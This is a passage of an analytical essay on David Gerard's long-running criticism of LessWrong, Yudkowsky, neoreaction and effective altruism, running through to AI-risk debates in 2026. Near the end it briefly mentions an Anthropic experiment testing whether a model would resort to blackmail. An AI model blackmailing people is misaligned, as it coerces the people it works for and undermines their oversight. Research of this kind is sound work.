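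In the *Todays xkcd* thread, members discussed one of Yudkowsky's charges against the wiki. According to RationalWiki's article, punishing a copy of you counts as punishing you in timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky called this either malicious or wilfully ignorant, since the theory is about how to choose and includes no position on copies. A member called XiXiDu thought "malicious" was a huge exaggeration, but others caught XiXiDu quoting Roko selectively in support. TobyBartels said that the sentence was an error and that he couldn't tell whether it was malicious. That seems right for this example, and it falls well short of showing that Gerard lied. By 2021 the article covered copies and decision theory in separate sections.

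Bensinger made a better complaint when the ban ended in October 2015. He wrote that commenters had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that people had never needed anyone else's agreement to post something on LessWrong. RationalWiki's introduction described the basilisk as an argument used to win people over to the cause or even get them to donate, yet nobody had produced an example of anyone using it that way. The introduction still gave much the same impression in 2021, although the editors mentioned further down that Roko was pointing out a possible flaw in Yudkowsky's plan.

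### Belief and deference among members

Sandifer, who calls Yudkowsky a crackpot, agreed in 2016 that the basilisk "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people" and that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in it. That year, about 1,600 current and former LessWrong readers answered a survey question about whether they had ever felt any anxiety over the basilisk. Of these, 79.4 per cent said no, 8.8 per cent said yes, and 11.8 per cent said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose whether to take part, and feeling anxious about an idea is different from believing it. Still, 142 people said yes without qualification, so the distress that RationalWiki's editors described was probably real for a small minority.

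Gerard's claims about Yudkowsky's standing were better supported. One member in the *Todays xkcd* thread was grateful for the affair because it had shown that Yudkowsky was human, after long idealising him "to an unhealthy degree", but still trusted Yudkowsky's judgement "way over my own". Another said they had got over a similar fixation on Yudkowsky and were now working on one with Scott Alexander. A third was among several people Yudkowsky had banned without warning from LessWrong's Facebook group after they took part in threads about the Slate article. Yudkowsky explained that he had been clearing out stupid comments. The banned member asked what the stupid comment had been, and whether there was "any atonement procedure" for getting back in.

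But in that thread members also told Yudkowsky at length that he had handled the basilisk terribly. One drafted the light-hearted apology he should have made years before. Another told him it was poor damage control to write twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki when nobody had brought it up. Somebody proposed that MIRI raise money by selling plush basilisks. People in awe of a leader don't usually talk to him like this. Members had been telling Yudkowsky since 2010 that the ban was a mistake, and it lasted mainly because he could delete what they wrote.

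## Gerard's case against the rationalists after he left

After 2014, Gerard's criticism became more political. As a member, he had complained that LessWrong protected libertarian assumptions. He now used RationalWiki, Wikipedia and a friend's book to tell outsiders that the site had ties to neoreaction, Curtis Yarvin's anti-democratic movement.

### The link to neoreaction

Gerard started working on RationalWiki's article about neoreaction in early 2014. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard pointed out in one of his first edits that Michael Anissimov, who had worked for years at Yudkowsky's institute, later became a neoreactionary. This was true, and Gerard often used it as evidence.

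Anissimov told TracingWoodgrains that he began volunteering at the institute around 2002, aged nineteen, and started reading Yarvin in about 2008 or 2009. He kept quiet about it at work because he feared that politics would overshadow the institute's goals and alienate his LessWrong friends, whom he remembered as typical Berkeley liberals. He spoke openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. He then started a blog called MoreRight. Rationalists linked to it at first but soon distanced themselves from it. If his account is accurate, a committed insider did become a neoreactionary, but he expected the other insiders to reject him for it, and they largely did.

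The community's best-known writers were hostile to neoreaction. Yudkowsky thought people should block neoreactionaries and delete their comments, and Scott Alexander wrote a long rebuttal of their claims. In his only post about LessWrong, Yarvin called the rationalists humourless servants of power and renamed the site "Less Wrongthink". In one survey, fewer than 2 per cent of LessWrong's members described themselves as neoreactionaries.

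The survey is good evidence against the idea that LessWrong was a neoreactionary site, but it doesn't measure how many neoreactionaries had come through the site. The movement was tiny, so even 1 per cent of a large forum could have mattered to it. Apart from the numbers, Gerard thought Alexander was far too charitable and calm about neoreactionaries, even while rebutting them, and less generous to the social justice left. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a patient rebuttal weakens a fringe idea or makes it look respectable, which people outside LessWrong also disagree about.

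One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where TracingWoodgrains reposted his article in 2024, told him he had understated the link. The commenter wrote that even if the two groups had once been distinct, they no longer seemed to be, citing Manifest, a conference popular with rationalists, and Yarvin's afterparty. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses the community of having incubated race science and "an affection for autocracy". Others therefore share Gerard's view, though a party in 2024 is weak evidence of what LessWrong was like in 2014.

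Gerard sometimes claimed more than he could support. In Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, he cited a piece from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, which said that neoreaction grew out of comments on LessWrong. This can't be right, because Yarvin started his blog in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. Gerard also cited TechCrunch, which more accurately mentioned in passing that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on tech sites such as Hacker News and LessWrong.

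### *Neoreaction a Basilisk* and the 2021 podcast

In 2016 Gerard's friend Elizabeth Sandifer raised money for *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a self-published book of essays. The title essay is about Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Nick Land, a philosopher associated with neoreaction. Gerard copyedited it as a volunteer, and Sandifer sent it to him in 2,000-word instalments as she wrote, according to her website, Eruditorum Press (2016). While advertising the book that May, he said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity", and Sandifer's acknowledgements thank him for pointing her to sources. The book is therefore poor independent support for his claims about LessWrong.

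In the comments on Sandifer's announcement, Gerard objected to being described as having read neoreactionaries "before it was cool". "No, I didn't read them then either," he wrote. He repeated his old joke that life is too short for Moldbug (Yarvin), and added that Sandifer had done all the reading so that nobody else had to. Gerard had read at least a little in 2012, but he said he was no expert on what the movement's writers believed.

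Gerard's criticism found a larger audience in February 2021, when the *New York Times* published a critical article about Alexander and his blog, Slate Star Codex. Gerard had sent its reporter, Cade Metz, so much material that he said he could "see the ghosts" of it in the text. He had wanted a stronger article but thought this one good enough. Alexander, who had never worked in the technology industry, gave a more innocent explanation for his following there in *Statement on New York Times Article*. He said these readers liked the blog because it discussed scientific and technological progress, especially AI.

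The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who sympathises with the rationalists, took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) accepted this in one sense, because some people who are taught to think for themselves about things that matter will think bad things. He judged the benefit worth the risk, though Gerard evidently disagreed.

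That year Gerard and Sandifer, who had worked together for years on the case against Alexander, were guests on *I Don't Speak German*, a podcast about the far right. They appeared in a special episode on Alexander with digressions into LessWrong. The hosts credited each of them with an "acclaimed takedown". According to the episode notes, the episode would explain why Gerard was responsible for Elon Musk's relationship with the musician Grimes. The notes linked to RationalWiki's article on Alexander and a recent essay by Sandifer about how to kill people with bad writing.

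### The dispute over his Wikipedia editing

Gerard was meanwhile editing Wikipedia's articles about the people he was attacking elsewhere. TracingWoodgrains found that he was the most frequent editor of the LessWrong article. Gerard had added the survey about neoreactionaries to it himself, but he later questioned the survey's reliability several times, then removed it while giving neoreaction its own section. As a source for the connection, he cited an essay about Sandifer's book by a writer in her circle, so a claim he had helped her research appeared on Wikipedia credited to someone else. In June 2020, the day after Alexander announced that the *Times* was writing about him, Gerard began reworking Alexander's page too.

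Wikipedia's policy is that an editor in a significant dispute with someone, on or off the site, shouldn't edit that person's biography. Gerard replied that his accusers had no evidence, and asked them for Wikipedia edits that showed a conflict of interest. In an earlier argument about effective altruism, he had said that opposing a fringe movement doesn't compromise an editor the way advocating for it does. He had a point, since an encyclopedia can't exclude everyone who thinks badly of a subject. But the policy covers personal disputes whichever side is right, and Gerard had been supplying a reporter with material about Alexander. In 2021 Wikipedia's editors voted to ban him from the topic of Alexander.

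### *Ineffective altruism*

Gerard set out his case most fully in *Ineffective altruism* on 6 February 2023, three months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. The piece begins more kindly than his earlier writing on the movement. The RationalWiki article he started in 2014 described effective altruists as well-off libertarians congratulating each other on choosing their charities well. In 2023 he accepted that measuring what a charity achieves is reasonable and that the movement had many good people working very hard, but he blamed those running it.

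Gerard says the rationalists "more or less" took over effective altruism. By his account, the movement began as several separate groups, most of them trying to get more out of each dollar spent on ordinary charity, but the AI group kept doing the organisational work, so the others could never dismiss its ideas as ridiculous. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for how the movement divided its money or staff, which would have shown how far the takeover went. He also says that Yudkowsky came up with the movement's name. TracingWoodgrains agrees that Yudkowsky was the first to use the phrase, but adds that Yudkowsky shrugs off the idea that he coined it.

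Gerard then accuses Yudkowsky and his followers of preaching an imminent apocalypse and asking for money to stop it. "To avert it, you must give them all the money you have," he writes. This is a caricature of MIRI, which did ask for donations on the ground that it was working to prevent a catastrophe, as would any group that believed in one. Gerard writes that they believe the danger is real, and he calls Yudkowsky a crank. He was less careful on Wikipedia, where he once argued that effective altruism was a fringe theory because its members kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an excellent charitable cause, though the basilisk was never the reason they gave for donating.

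He is harshest about MIRI, which he says "collects mathematicians and sets them to work doing very little indeed", apart from an occasional paper. He names its large donors as the investor Peter Thiel, until 2016, and then Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He also says that the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, is "literally" more effective. A short list of papers is fair evidence of low output, but the comparison with Make-A-Wish also depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether MIRI's work could make one less likely. Gerard is right if the chance of either is nil, but he takes that for granted, so anyone who already disagrees with him about AI has no reason to accept the comparison.

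Gerard's main evidence that the subculture worships wealth is a post Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 after meeting some chief executives and hedge-fund traders, who "seemed happier and more alive" to him. Gerard jokingly asks whether Yudkowsky had never heard of cocaine, and notes that the financial crisis followed shortly afterwards. But the post was by one man and was fifteen years old when Gerard cited it. The purchase of Wytham Abbey, a grand house near Oxford that Gerard calls a castle, is better evidence about the movement's leaders, though it shows a taste for spending more than a reverence for the rich. He also accuses the movement of tolerating "scientific racists and eugenicists" if they have money or are old friends from the mailing lists, continuing his political complaint from LessWrong.

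The essay is strongest on FTX. Gerard calls the exchange's relationship with effective altruism an affinity fraud, in which a con man wins people's trust by being one of them. Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, had promoted FTX heavily to effective altruists, and in 2021 one effective altruist warned that the movement's portfolio was "highly tilted towards Facebook and FTX". Gerard also cites a report that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism had looked into allegations about Bankman-Fried's business practices as early as 2018 and taken no action. He wrote this before the trial, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. The label fits imperfectly, because victims of an affinity fraud usually hand over money, and many effective altruists received money from FTX. But their trust helped Bankman-Fried's reputation, and many lost their funding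 overnight when the exchange failed.

These claims are all about people and institutions. The essay barely addresses whether an advanced AI could endanger humanity. Gerard describes the belief in a sentence or two, calls LessWrong's philosophy "frankly bizarre", says he won't attempt to explain it, and refers readers to the basilisk article he mostly wrote. He comes closest to an argument when he attacks longtermism, the view that the welfare of future people should weigh heavily in decisions now. He mocks its adherents for caring more about 10^54 hypothetical simulated people than about real people who are suffering. This is a reasonable objection to some of their calculations, but a disaster that killed everyone now alive would be worth preventing even if nobody counted the simulated people.

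The worry is simpler than the essay suggests. Aaronson's post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the 2025 book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes it as the fear that an AI might soon exceed human abilities and kill everyone in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with. Someone who rejects this has to say which part is wrong. Perhaps nobody will build such an AI, or its goals will be harmless, or people will be able to stop it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who also oppose the rationalists' position, did address the argument. They treated the book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom and complained that it gave too little evidence. Gerard had no such book to answer in 2023, but Yudkowsky had been publishing his reasons for well over a decade.

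### His later statements, and the events of 2026

Gerard has since applied his view of cryptocurrency to AI. In June 2023 he published a post about crypto promoters "pivoting to AI", which he summarised as "The same grift by the same grifters." The post's phrase about pivoting became the name of a site, *Pivot to AI*, where he mocks the industry every weekday. He has made much the same case in interviews. According to the episode notes for *Stupid Sexy Privacy*, he argues that the AI bubble, like crypto, is a scam funded by venture capitalists. Stilgherrian, an Australian podcaster, called an October 2024 interview with him "The 9pm AI Just Doesn't Work", and in February 2026 introduced him as still waiting for the bubble to burst.

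He has also kept attacking the idea of AI risk. An August 2025 instalment of *Pivot to AI* is titled "AI doomsday and AI heaven: live forever in AI God", and in April 2026 he wrote that Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive at Microsoft, had gone "AI doomsday crank". He very probably also wrote an April 2025 forum post about how to explain the rationalists to normal people. The circulating copies are unsigned, but the writer has spent years explaining bitcoin as a story of crooks and con men, and uses a version of *Pivot to AI*'s slogan, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong." The post's one-sentence explanation is that LessWrong exists so that Yudkowsky can live forever as an emulation inside an AI god. That is at most a guess about Yudkowsky's motives, and the danger from AI would be the same whatever he hoped to gain.

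Gerard thinks AI can do harm. In March 2026 he covered the use of chatbots in choosing military targets, under the line "what if Anthropic and OpenAI were both bad". He worries about what people will do with machines that work badly. He could be right about that even if Yudkowsky is also right to worry about machines that work extremely well.

The idea that AI doesn't work has become hard to defend. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic decided its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public, and gave access to only about 50 organisations. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Gerard often points out that a company can overstate how dangerous its product is, but marketing doesn't easily explain the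 discovery of a bug that experts had missed for so long.

Skill at finding bugs is evidence about what AI can do, but it doesn't settle whether a much more capable machine would pursue goals its makers didn't want, which is what worries the rationalists. A model that hacks well because someone asked it to is dangerous mainly when people misuse it.

Gerard's suspicion of the companies has some support from inside one of them. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on an experiment that tested whether a model would resort to blackmail. The researcher said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. An experiment designed to persuade can still be sound, but that purpose is a reason to ask how contrived the scenario was.

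It has become harder to argue that the fear is a way of raising money. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public note. It spread so widely that Lichtenberg (2026) asked, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, what made it different from earlier warnings. In the passage Duncan quotes, Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely fear it may wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that their alarm is "not a marketing stunt". His resignation is good evidence that he meant it, but weaker evidence that his colleagues share the fear.

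Gerard had already granted in 2023 that the rationalists meant what they said, and sincere people can still be mistaken. He could once present their belief about extinction as the peculiarity of a subculture that lived on donations, but by Coxon's account the people who build AI for a living now hold it too. Calling Yudkowsky a crank is no longer much of an answer to them, though they may still be wrong about extinction. Their belief also has no bearing on how well MIRI spent its money or why effective altruists trusted Bankman-Fried.
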